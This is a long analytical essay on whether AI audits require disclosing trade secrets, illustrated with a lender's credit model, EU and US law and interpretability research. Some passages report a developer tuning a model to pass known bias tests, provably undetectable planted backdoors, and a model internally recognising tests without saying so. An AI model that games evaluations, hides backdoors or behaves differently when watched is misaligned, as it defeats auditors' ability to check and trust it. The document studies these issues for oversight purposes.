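# Transparency, Proprietary Protection and Accountability in AI Governance: Whether the Trilemma Can Be Escaped

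## Three aims that seem to exclude one another

Transparency, proprietary protection and accountability are three aims of artificial intelligence (AI) governance. Transparency lets outsiders see how a system works. Proprietary protection lets a company keep its methods from rivals. Accountability makes someone answer for what the system does. The aims conflict if checking a system requires the company to hand over its technical internals, because the company may then lose the secret its business depends on.

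### A lender with a secret model

A lender might use a machine-learning model to approve or refuse personal loans. The model takes an applicant's income, employment and repayment history and returns a decision. Training on past loans sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The lender, as model owner, keeps the weights, code and training data secret.

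An applicant who is refused credit wants to know why, and whether someone of another race or sex with the same finances would have got the same answer. Both concerns arose in Massachusetts's settlement with a student-loan company that had allegedly never tested its AI models for discrimination and had sent refusal notices without accurate reasons, according to the National Law Review. The models allegedly also used default rates at applicants' colleges, to the disadvantage of some racial groups. In November 2026 the watchdog group Better Markets complained that AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, does not address fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

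A regulator looks at the whole body of decisions. In November 2020 the CFPB, the US consumer finance bureau, required Upstart, a lending company with its own AI model, to give notice before significant changes to the model, supply technical documentation periodically, test for adverse impact and for predictive accuracy by group, submit the results, and research less discriminatory alternatives. These requirements illustrate what a regulator may want, but they are not a guide to current US policy, because the bureau has recently rolled back its fair-lending rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

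Competitors want the model itself, or enough information about its inputs and training to build one as good. They would pay a lot for the weights, which are of little use to an applicant. Whether the trilemma holds depends on whether the regulator needs the weights too.

### Four terms

*Transparency* has a broad and a narrow sense. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) uses the broad sense, which is making the inner workings of AI systems understandable to the people they concern. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, defend the narrower sense of making hidden things visible. They distinguish disclosure, where outsiders see the material itself, from explanation, where the company chooses what to tell them and they cannot check it. Disclosure here means giving technical internals (code, weights, training data, documentation) to a specified audience, which may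 be the whole public or a single expert sworn to confidentiality.

*Proprietary protection* here rests mainly on trade secrecy. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* lists exposure to copyright claims among companies' other motives for silence, but wanting to avoid lawsuits does not make information a trade secret.

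*Accountability* is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Busuioc and colleagues, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, argue that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because someone must still use the information to question the actor and act if the answers fall short.

*Verification* means establishing that a stated property of a system holds, using evidence that does not rest on the model owner's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The auditor is whoever does the checking on behalf of others, whether a regulator, a hired firm or an independent body. Suppose the lender states that its demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in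 the share of favourable decisions they receive, is at most four percentage points for men and women. If the model approves 62 per cent of men and 58 per cent of women, the statement is true. Verification can establish this, but not whether a four-point gap is acceptable or whether anyone will act if it is not.

### The argument

With these terms the conflict takes the form of an argument with three premises:

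1. Accountability requires verification.
2. Verification requires disclosure of technical internals.
3. Disclosure forfeits proprietary protection.

The argument has three premises: accountability requires verification, verification requires disclosure, and disclosure ends proprietary protection. If all three are true, a model owner whom others hold accountable loses its proprietary protection. The inference is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

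The case for premise 1 is that nobody can judge an explanation unless they can tell whether it is true. Busuioc and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a learning algorithm disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. People who tried to challenge the system were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs, so the officials they complained to lacked the information to answer them.

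*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems that Premise 2 draws on. The first, the edit problem, is that whoever holds a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. If the lender sends the regulator a table of approval rates, the regulator has only the lender's word that the table matches the model. The second, the bundling problem, is that verifying one piece of information requires revealing others. A driver's licence proves its holder's age only because it also shows the face, name and other details that tie the date of birth to that person. To confirm the approval rates for itself, the regulator would, on this view, need the model and the data, and would learn everything else they reveal.

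Premise 3 rests on what the same paper calls the copy problem. Once someone has a piece of information, usually no technical barrier stops them from using it or passing it on. A lender can recover a stolen laptop but has no comparable way to take back the contents of a file.

### Verification dilemmas in law

Lawyers faced this difficulty well before AI. In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) describe a general form of it, which they call a verification dilemma. A party has to prove a fact about information it wants to keep private, and must either reveal far more than that fact or reveal nothing and accept the consequences of leaving it unproved. They find this pattern in the law of personal privacy, business deals, government oversight and trade secret litigation.

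In the opening case, TargetSmart, a consulting firm for Democratic campaigns, was negotiating with an investment firm called GHP and had to show what its business was worth. It handed over source code, client information and vendor agreements under a non-disclosure agreement. TargetSmart later alleged in a complaint that GHP was acting for TargetSmart's chief competitor and leaked the material to that company. The economist Kenneth Arrow had described the underlying paradox in 1962. Buyers will not pay for information until they have seen it, but by then they no longer need to pay.

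The law usually permits the disclosure and punishes misuse. Bamberger and colleagues think this inadequate, and their reasons are the best defence of premise 3. A non-disclosure agreement offers damages after a leak, if the victim can prove one, and does not bind third parties who receive the material. Material under court protective orders also leaks, and the orders can keep a lawyer from telling a client what the evidence is. Even an honest engineer who has studied a rival's method cannot unlearn it. And a trade secret must stay secret to keep its legal status, so a litigant who reveals one in a public filing and then loses the case has lost the secret too. These are reasons to call disclosure risky, but they do not show that every disclosure forfeits protection, which is what premise 3 asserts.

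The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, rejects the all-or-nothing framing for AI. The public can receive aggregate results, regulators detailed validation studies, and independent auditors the code under a confidentiality agreement. In a March 2026 ruling on a health insurer's tool for predicting how long patients need care, a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer to produce specified categories of documents but did not ask it to publish source code. For the lender, the equivalent first step would be to release approval rates by group, which expose nothing confidential. The edit problem remains, because those rates come from the lender's own records.

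The lender also has different incentives from TargetSmart. A firm that wants a deal has a motive to prove its claims because it loses the deal if it stays silent, while a lender with no duty to submit to an audit loses little by refusing one. A better method of proof would therefore help the firm at once, but the lender would need legal pressure before it agreed to use one.

### Two aims without the third

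Each pair of aims has an example, of varying purity.

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner became more accountable after a court forced it to give up secrecy. From 2011 prosecutors relied on the office's Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that analysed mixtures of DNA from crime scenes. The office called the program proprietary and refused to show defence lawyers the source code. As Bamberger and colleagues recount, Judge Valerie Caproni held in 2016 that the office had no legitimate proprietary interest and ordered it to reveal the code under a protective order. A defence expert then found an undisclosed function that discarded data in certain circumstances without notifying the user, and argued that the office must have added it after the validation studies on which courts had relied. The discovery cast doubt on thousands of cases. The case does not prove premise 2, even though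 the flaw came to light only when an outsider read the code. The office had also refused to let defence experts run the program, so nobody knows what outside testing would have found.

The large AI companies combine transparency and proprietary protection with little accountability. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own AI models. Seven published quantitative safety results, and one company's report ran to more than two hundred pages. None gave outsiders a way to check that customers were getting the model described in the safety report, and six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly restrict it. One author did the scoring and the other checked the evidence, so individual scores may be wrong, but they also searched for counterexamples to every zero they recorded. The companies' transparency is limited,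 since they chose what to publish and withheld the model weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns of "transparency washing", the pursuit of openness that changes nothing of substance.

Upstart, the lender from the CFPB's list, comes closest to combining proprietary protection and accountability without public transparency. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, served for several years as independent monitor of Upstart's lending model and published four reports, the last in March 2024. The reports made the monitor's findings public, while Upstart kept the model private. The monitor found no evidence that variables in the model acted as close proxies for protected groups such as race, and no disparities in pricing, but it did find approval disparities for Black applicants. Protect Borrowers (2024) reported that Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations but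 rejected a key one, an alternative model that the monitor thought would cause fewer disparities. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to judge whether the alternative performed comparably. The monitor had enough information to recommend the alternative but could not require Upstart to adopt it.

Mathias Risse's *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* defines a trilemma as a situation with three goals, at least one of which must give way. The three aims fit that definition, but if all three premises hold, only one pair of aims is compatible. Premise 3 alone rules out combining disclosure with protection, and the three premises jointly rule out combining protection with accountability. Only disclosure and accountability can be combined, so the choice is a dilemma between protection and accountability, and choosing accountability requires transparency. The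 examples from the AI companies and from Upstart are possible only because transparency and disclosure can vary in degree and audience, which the bare argument does not take into account.

Several other trilemmas involve different aims. Risse's own trilemma involves a regulator's reach, its technological power and its commitment to human rights. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) is about helpfulness, calibration and autonomy in AI agents, *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) about training on human feedback, and *Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma* (2019) about clear rules, market integrity and innovation in finance. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) starts from a more closely related conflict, in which the law requires systems to be auditable but an audit endangers the audited assets.

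### Three versions of the separation claim

The usual way out is the separation claim, that verification does not need transparency. It comes in three strengths, and they deny different premises.

The weak version avoids public disclosure. An auditor sees the internals in confidence and tells everyone else what it found. This denies premise 3, because disclosure to one bound recipient need not destroy a secret. It also exposes an ambiguity in the argument. Premise 2 is plausible if "disclosure" means disclosure to an auditor, and premise 3 is plausible if it means disclosure to the world, but the conclusion follows only if the word means the same in both. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) described such an arrangement, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most advanced AI companies to have deep, secure access to non-public information, much as financial auditors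 do. They grade audits by how far the auditor must rely on the company's statements, and concede that the two highest of their four grades are not yet feasible. Only the highest would rule out material deception. Bluemke and colleagues raise the further objection that the auditor now knows the secret too, so somebody has to watch the auditor (the recursive oversight problem).

The middle version avoids disclosure even to the auditor, and so denies premise 2. The simplest method is black-box access, in which the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum that any auditor should have. The regulator could send the lender's model a thousand fictitious applications and count the approvals. More ambitious methods use cryptography or special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, proves that a statement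 is true without revealing anything else. Bamberger and colleagues credit Joshua Kroll and co-authors with proposing its use for algorithmic accountability in 2017. They add that something besides the proof must guarantee that the model in the proof is the one actually used, in this case to decide on loans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes processors that could attest to properties of a developer's computation without revealing weights or training data to a regulator, but classes the technique as needing more research before governments could rely on it for AI chips.

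The strong version says that accountability itself needs no transparency. One argument for it denies premise 1 and bases accountability on something other than checks of the system. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) comes close to this argument with an analogy to medicine, where regulators have approved drugs without fully knowing how they work. It holds that accountability for AI comes less from understanding a model than from rigorous and auditable procedures. But auditable procedures are open to inspection, so this approach still needs some transparency at the level of the institution. President Trump also rescinded one of the paper's examples, US Executive Order 14110 on AI testing and reporting, in January 2025.

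The other route accepts premise 1 and denies premise 2. It also adds a claim, absent from the original argument, that accountability needs transparency only for verification. This is doubtful in the case of the refused applicant, because even a flawless proof that the lender's parity gap is under four points would not show her why she was refused or whom to ask.

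## What transparency means and why regulators ask for it

The refused applicant, the regulator and a campaigner who wants the lender to publish its source code would all say they want transparency. Premise 2, that verification requires disclosing technical internals, is hard to assess without separating these demands.

### What a lender could disclose, to whom and how deeply

The lender has five kinds of material to disclose: documentation, source code, weights, training data and logs. The documentation describes the model's purpose, design and testing in the lender's own words. The source code contains the instructions for training the model and for turning an application into a decision. Logs record the model's operation, such as which version scored an application and when.

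The audience for disclosure may be the public, a regulator, an auditor or the person whom a decision affects. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* contrasts two kinds of US disclosure law. Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, federal agencies must release records to anyone who asks, with exemptions that include trade secrets. Other laws let regulators compel companies to hand over information for official oversight rather than to inform the public. The Freedom of Information Act reaches few commercial AI systems, even when the government uses them, because it covers only records that an agency controls, and a vendor that licenses a program to an agency often keeps control of the code.

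Access also varies in depth. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four types. Black-box access, the shallowest, is limited to inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights and internal computations, and train the model further to see how it changes. Outside-the-box access covers development records, including code, documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

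Development records are not simply a deeper layer of the model. An auditor who holds the weights still cannot see whether the lender ignored a warning from its own staff. An auditor who has read every internal memo, but has no access to the weights, cannot trace the model's calculations. Different questions about the same lender therefore call for different material:

| Question | Who might ask | What would help to answer it |
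|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse me? | Applicant | The main reasons, and the personal data behind them |
| Is the approval gap between men and women at most four points? | Regulator | The model's decisions on a suitable set of applications |
| Does the model infer race from other inputs? | Auditor | Weights and internal computations, with data on applicants' race |
| Did the past loans include enough borrowers from each group? | Auditor | Training data |
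| Did the lender know of a disparity before launch? | Regulator or court | Internal test reports and design records |
| Which version of the model made this decision? | Court | Logs |

"Full disclosure" could mean any row of this table or all of them, to one inspector or to everyone.

### From seeing a system to governing it

Most ethical guidelines for AI call for transparency. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments, universities and other bodies, and found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness came next with 68.

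The count shows that the word is popular, but the guidelines differed in what they called for. Jobin and colleagues grouped explainability, communication and disclosure under the same heading. The disclosures sought from organisations variously included their use of AI, the data they use, the system's limitations, who is responsible for it, and how much they invest in it. The review cites three documents that call for disclosing source code. Preferred methods also differed by author. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions.

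In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford describe the belief behind much of the enthusiasm for transparency. People sometimes assume that if they can see a system, they know how it works and can govern it. Ananny and Crawford trace the roots of this ideal and set out ten limitations to it. They ask whether anyone can open a "black box" at all, and whether opening it would ever be enough.

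The belief that disclosure lets regulators control a model assumes that they can understand what they receive and have the power to act on it. Either assumption can be wrong. A regulator might receive a lender's model weights and be unable to interpret them. Or it might understand the model but have no power to change it, much as Upstart's monitor could recommend a less discriminatory model but not impose one.

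Ananny and Crawford's criticism does not refute premise 2, however. They doubt that seeing a system is sufficient for governing it, whereas premise 2 is that disclosure is necessary for verifying it. Their account does offer a plausible explanation of the premise's appeal, since someone who thinks of knowledge as looking inside will easily assume that there is no other way to get it. The edit and bundling problems give the premise better support.

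Some people want transparency for reasons other than verification. The Knight Institute essay argues that democratic participation requires public disclosure, particularly where governments buy AI from private vendors. It criticises Joshua Kroll and his co-authors, early proponents of cryptographic checks on algorithms, for a version of accountability in which developers can show that they followed the rules but the public has no say in what the rules are. If that objection is right, even a perfect method of secret verification would not satisfy this part of the demand for transparency.

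### The case for deep access

Casper and colleagues make the best technical case for something like premise 2. They point out that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. A black-box audit can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that a fault is absent. The results also depend on which queries the auditor chose. A model may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to pass them.

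White-box access helps an auditor search for faults more efficiently. In a neural network, the auditor can calculate the gradient, which shows how the output would change if each input changed slightly. The auditor can then follow the gradient towards inputs that make the system fail. With black-box access, the auditor has to estimate the gradient from many queries, or find an attack on a different, open model and hope it also works on the audited one. On the lender's model, a gradient search might find two nearly identical applicants with opposite results. Many credit models are collections of decision trees, which have no useful gradient, but an auditor who has the trees can read off the thresholds at which a decision changes.

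Internal inspection can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of flattery. A white-box auditor can train a classifier, a second and simpler model, to predict from the chatbot's internal state whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to that information. An auditor of the lender could similarly try to recover applicants' race from the model's internal values. Failure would be reassuring, but success would not settle whether the model uses race in its decisions, because a model can carry that information without using it.

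Development records instead serve to trace a fault to somebody's decision. They show what the company knew, which shortcuts it took and how it responded to its own test results. Casper and colleagues also point to audits of widely used training datasets that found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse content. They expect developers to take fewer risks if they must show such records to an auditor.

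The paper surveys existing techniques and does not compare audits of one system at different levels of access, so a regulator cannot use it to estimate how many more faults deeper access would find. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones and that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. They conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny, and that anyone who wants more scrutiny should grant more access. This is weaker than premise 2, but it supports a graded version in which the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. For example, checking that the approval gap stays within four points over a fixed set of applications takes much less access than checking that the model never uses race.

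Deep access also does not require handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor runs any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, this allows every test that full white-box access allows. In one proposed design, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs those tests on the real ones. However, the results can still expose the parameters, because some combinations of weights and internal values would let an auditor reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues regard designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem.

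In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published nine months later, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur agree that black-box audits are limited, since they reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. But they rank black-box evidence higher than Casper and colleagues do, because an auditor can attribute it with certainty to the system, while evidence from code or training data is less conclusive about what the system does. They also think access to the entire development process is often unnecessary, since an audit that has to work for many systems cannot depend on details specific to each one.

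Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much more an auditor needs. The regulator first chooses a presumption, for example that the lender complies, and an acceptable rate of error. How much evidence is needed to overturn the presumption is then a statistical question. The presumption also affects access, because the auditor must find evidence against a lender that the law presumes compliant, while a lender presumed to be in violation must produce the evidence itself and so has a reason to open its records.

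Opinion has moved towards deeper access to the most advanced AI companies. One sign is that Brundage and colleagues proposed secure access to non-public information in 2026. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary system that had gone beyond black-box access and limited background information. EU law now lets a public authority demand far more.

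### What the EU AI Act assumes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a good test of whether regulators accept premise 2, because it specifies which internals an authority may obtain and under what conditions. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

*Article 11* of the EU AI Act requires a company to write technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market, so that authorities can assess whether the system complies. *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. The lender would have to explain the model's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model optimises for, and where the training data came from. It would also have to report accuracy for particular groups and include dated and signed test reports. The list does not include source code or weights.

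The company writes this documentation itself, so the documentation alone does not solve the edit problem. Under Article 21, authorities can also obtain the system's automatic logs on a reasoned request. Article 74 gives the supervising authority, which for a bank is normally its financial supervisor, full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. Under Article 74(13), the authority can access source code only if the code is necessary for assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and the authority has either exhausted testing and checks based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

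If "internals" means source code, premise 2 is incompatible with requiring an authority to try other methods first. That requirement would be pointless if every verification needed the code. Casper and colleagues report that Google, when lobbying on a draft of the Act in 2021, asserted that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code. They call this assertion unsubstantiated, and the final text does not adopt it, since the Act allows for cases in which other methods fail.

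But documentation and training data are technical internals too, and the authority can obtain them without first showing that black-box tests are inadequate. EU lawmakers therefore assumed that a regulator generally needs some disclosure, and left whether it needs code to be decided case by case. They rejected premise 3, since Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential.

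The ranking of materials fits machine learning awkwardly. The authority gets a lender's loan records before its code, even though the records may be harder for a rival to replace than the code, much of which may come from standard software packages. Article 74 does not mention weights. A lender could argue that weights are neither documentation nor source code, although the Act preserves authorities' general powers over products, which may be broader.

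For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act requires different disclosures for different audiences. *Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation for authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation for authorities includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, as Prighter's *Annex XI* shows, but the article does not require providers to publish either.

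The Commission can request that documentation and any further information it needs under *Article 91*. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate the model itself, through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate EU-wide risks, without first having to find the documents insufficient.

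*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies how deep such an evaluation may go. The Commission may demand access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and may inspect and modify the system's state while using it. It may demand every level of access the company's employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which should make it harder to prepare the model for their tests. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the regulation, like Casper and colleagues, makes the depth of access depend on the question being examined.

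### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

Only some of these rules currently apply. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to a timeline by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The Commission has had the power to evaluate those models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

The duties for high-risk uses such as credit assessment were due to start on the same day in August, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Until then, a financial supervisor has no high-risk requirements to check a lender's source code against.

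The Omnibus also keeps a generous exemption for older systems. The Act will cover a private lender's model that was in use before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders retrain their models as new repayment data arrive, so whether the Act covers these models may depend on whether retraining counts as such a change.

### Transparency without verification in Colorado

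Colorado's legislators also chose transparency, but of a different kind. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law before it had taken effect. The new statute, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the earlier law's duty of care and annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes how, after complaints from industry and the federal government, the state shifted from substantive duties about discrimination to openness about the use of automated decisions.

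The statute covers lending. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises the duties. Developers of a decision system must tell the businesses that use it about its intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. A lender that refuses an applicant must explain the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. It must also tell the applicant how to ask for human review, and she can have wrong personal data corrected. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so the applicant cannot sue under it.

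The detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general's stated focus on "egregious and intentional violations" gave businesses nothing concrete to base their plans on.

This is more useful to the refused applicant than a technical file in a supervisor's office, but she receives the lender's own explanation and cannot check it. The attorney general could examine the required records in an investigation, yet none of the duties described requires an outsider to test the model or measure its approval gap. Colorado's legislators did not need premise 2 to ask for this kind of transparency, because its main purpose is to inform people and let them contest decisions.

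California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The state's privacy act requires some businesses to submit risk assessments but, according to Cen and Alur, does not require them to reveal trade secrets in those assessments. Illinois has put more weight on verification, with an AI safety law that requires an independent audit every year.

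## Whether full disclosure makes a system checkable

Suppose the lender publishes all its documentation, source code, weights, training data and logs. If outsiders still cannot verify the lender's main claims, the lender has given up its secrets and much of the regulator's problem remains.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Only the claim that disclosure is often unnecessary contradicts premise 2, that verification requires disclosure.

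### What the published files leave open

An analyst can read a program's code or run the program and watch what it does. Kroll and colleagues think reading code is a poor way to predict what a program will do, even for experts. Their example is Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users. It came from a common programming error in open-source code, which anyone could read, but it passed the project's review and went unnoticed for two years. Leading commercial tools for finding this type of error also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they searched for.

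Source code is even less informative for machine learning, because it shows how the lender trained the model, but the rule for approving loans comes from the data. The lender therefore has to publish the weights as well, so that anyone can run the model and calculate the approval gap between men and women on a fixed set of applications. Any finite set of tests leaves all other applications unchecked, but reading the code can extend what each test covers. For example, if the code shows that the program treats all incomes between $30,000 and $40,000 alike, a single test covers the whole band.

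Full disclosure also leaves open whether the published model is the one that refused the applicant. She could enter her details into the downloaded copy. A different result would suggest that the lender used another model or has updated it since, but a matching refusal would not prove that the lender used the published model. Logs do not settle the matter, because whoever runs the system can rewrite them. A program's behaviour also depends on the software around it, and the same line of code can have a radically different effect with a different version of a shared library.

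Random selection makes cheating easier to hide. Suppose the lender's program picks borderline applicants at random for human review. An employee could rerun the program until a friend's name came up, and the final list would still be consistent with the published code. Kroll and colleagues add that some systems update themselves after every decision, so any disclosure is out of date as soon as the company makes it.

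### X's recommendation code

In July 2026 Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, promised to publish its entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matched the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) notes that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. In 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, it published recommendation code but withheld the training data and model weights.

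The August 2026 release went much further. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), it included the working coefficients for ranking posts and the filters that determine which posts users see. *Auf GitHub* (Pensler) describes the release as the source code behind the "For You" feed, which is less than the entire codebase Musk had promised.

The feed's ranking system predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to give the post's score. Copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. If a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.5 per cent chance of copying its link, the like contributes 0.1 to the score and the link 0.2.

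The coefficients therefore show how X values different reactions. The probabilities come from a trained model called Phoenix and depend on each user's history, which X could not publish without exposing its users. A reader of the public code also cannot tell whether X's servers run it. Musk offered to have outside reviewers check this, which would require access to X's servers as well as the published files.

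### Limits on exact checking

Mathematics also limits what anyone can learn from a complete set of files. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others do not.

The proof can use a property as simple as "approves at least one applicant". Suppose a checker could decide this for every program. For any program and input, we could write a new program that runs the old one on that input and, if it finishes, approves everyone. The new program approves someone only if the old one finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes on any input, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

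The theorem rules out a universal checker, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Kroll and colleagues stress that analysts can establish properties for restricted classes of programs, especially if the designers planned for such analysis.

A fixed-size neural network that passes each input through its layers once belongs to such a class. It performs a fixed number of steps and always finishes. Since computers store numbers with limited precision, it also has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle an auditor could try them all. But an application form with 20 fields and 100 possible values for each allows 10<sup>40</sup> applications. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> years.

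Exact methods that avoid trying every input can still take too long. In a common type of network, each unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once an auditor fixes which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to check, but a network with *n* units can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> on-off patterns. Guy Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that checking properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. This result concerns the worst case, so an auditor may still be able to check a small credit model. Faster approximate methods can also prove some properties of larger networks, but they sometimes return no answer.

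In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer of certain kinds of model can plant a flaw that no feasible test can find, even when the tester has the weights.

### Reading a model's internals

Auditors do not always need an exact proof. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, and their methods could give an auditor good evidence from published weights, but results so far are mixed.

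Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether information inside a model shows up in its answers. They gave two small language models 400 short patient cases, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous. One, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45 per cent. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise hazardous cases from Qwen's internal values. Its AUROC was 98 per cent, meaning it had a 98 per cent chance of ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. Basu and colleagues describe the difference between the two percentages as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

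That number overstates the gap. It is a ranking score minus a detection rate, and these are different measures. The researchers also counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained certain keywords, and a refined count raised Qwen's detection rate to 73 per cent. Most of the hazardous cases were vignettes written by a doctor, while most of the harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only this difference in origin would score about 83 per cent.

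The researchers also tried to use the internal information to correct the models' mistakes. The second model, Steerling-8B, routes its calculations through thousands of labelled medical concepts that a user can turn up or down.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switch off hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
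| Qwen: fix 20 hazard-related features at the level seen in detected cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push layer 22 towards its state in detected cases | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push layer 23 the same way, twice as hard | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Even the best method left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected. But an auditor has to find faults rather than repair them, so the failed corrections matter less for verification than the gap between Qwen's internals and its answers. Someone who had looked only at the internals might have concluded that Qwen reliably recognises hazards, when its answers missed many of them.

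*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap to argue against making interpretability the decisive condition for deployment. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. It argues that the field mainly lacks evaluation criteria and should judge its findings by whether they lead to concrete decisions and interventions.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a useful tool for studying larger models. One copy of a language model learns to describe an internal state in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the state from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this tool to find cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test but did not say so in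 its output. An auditor who saw only the output could have missed these cases. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

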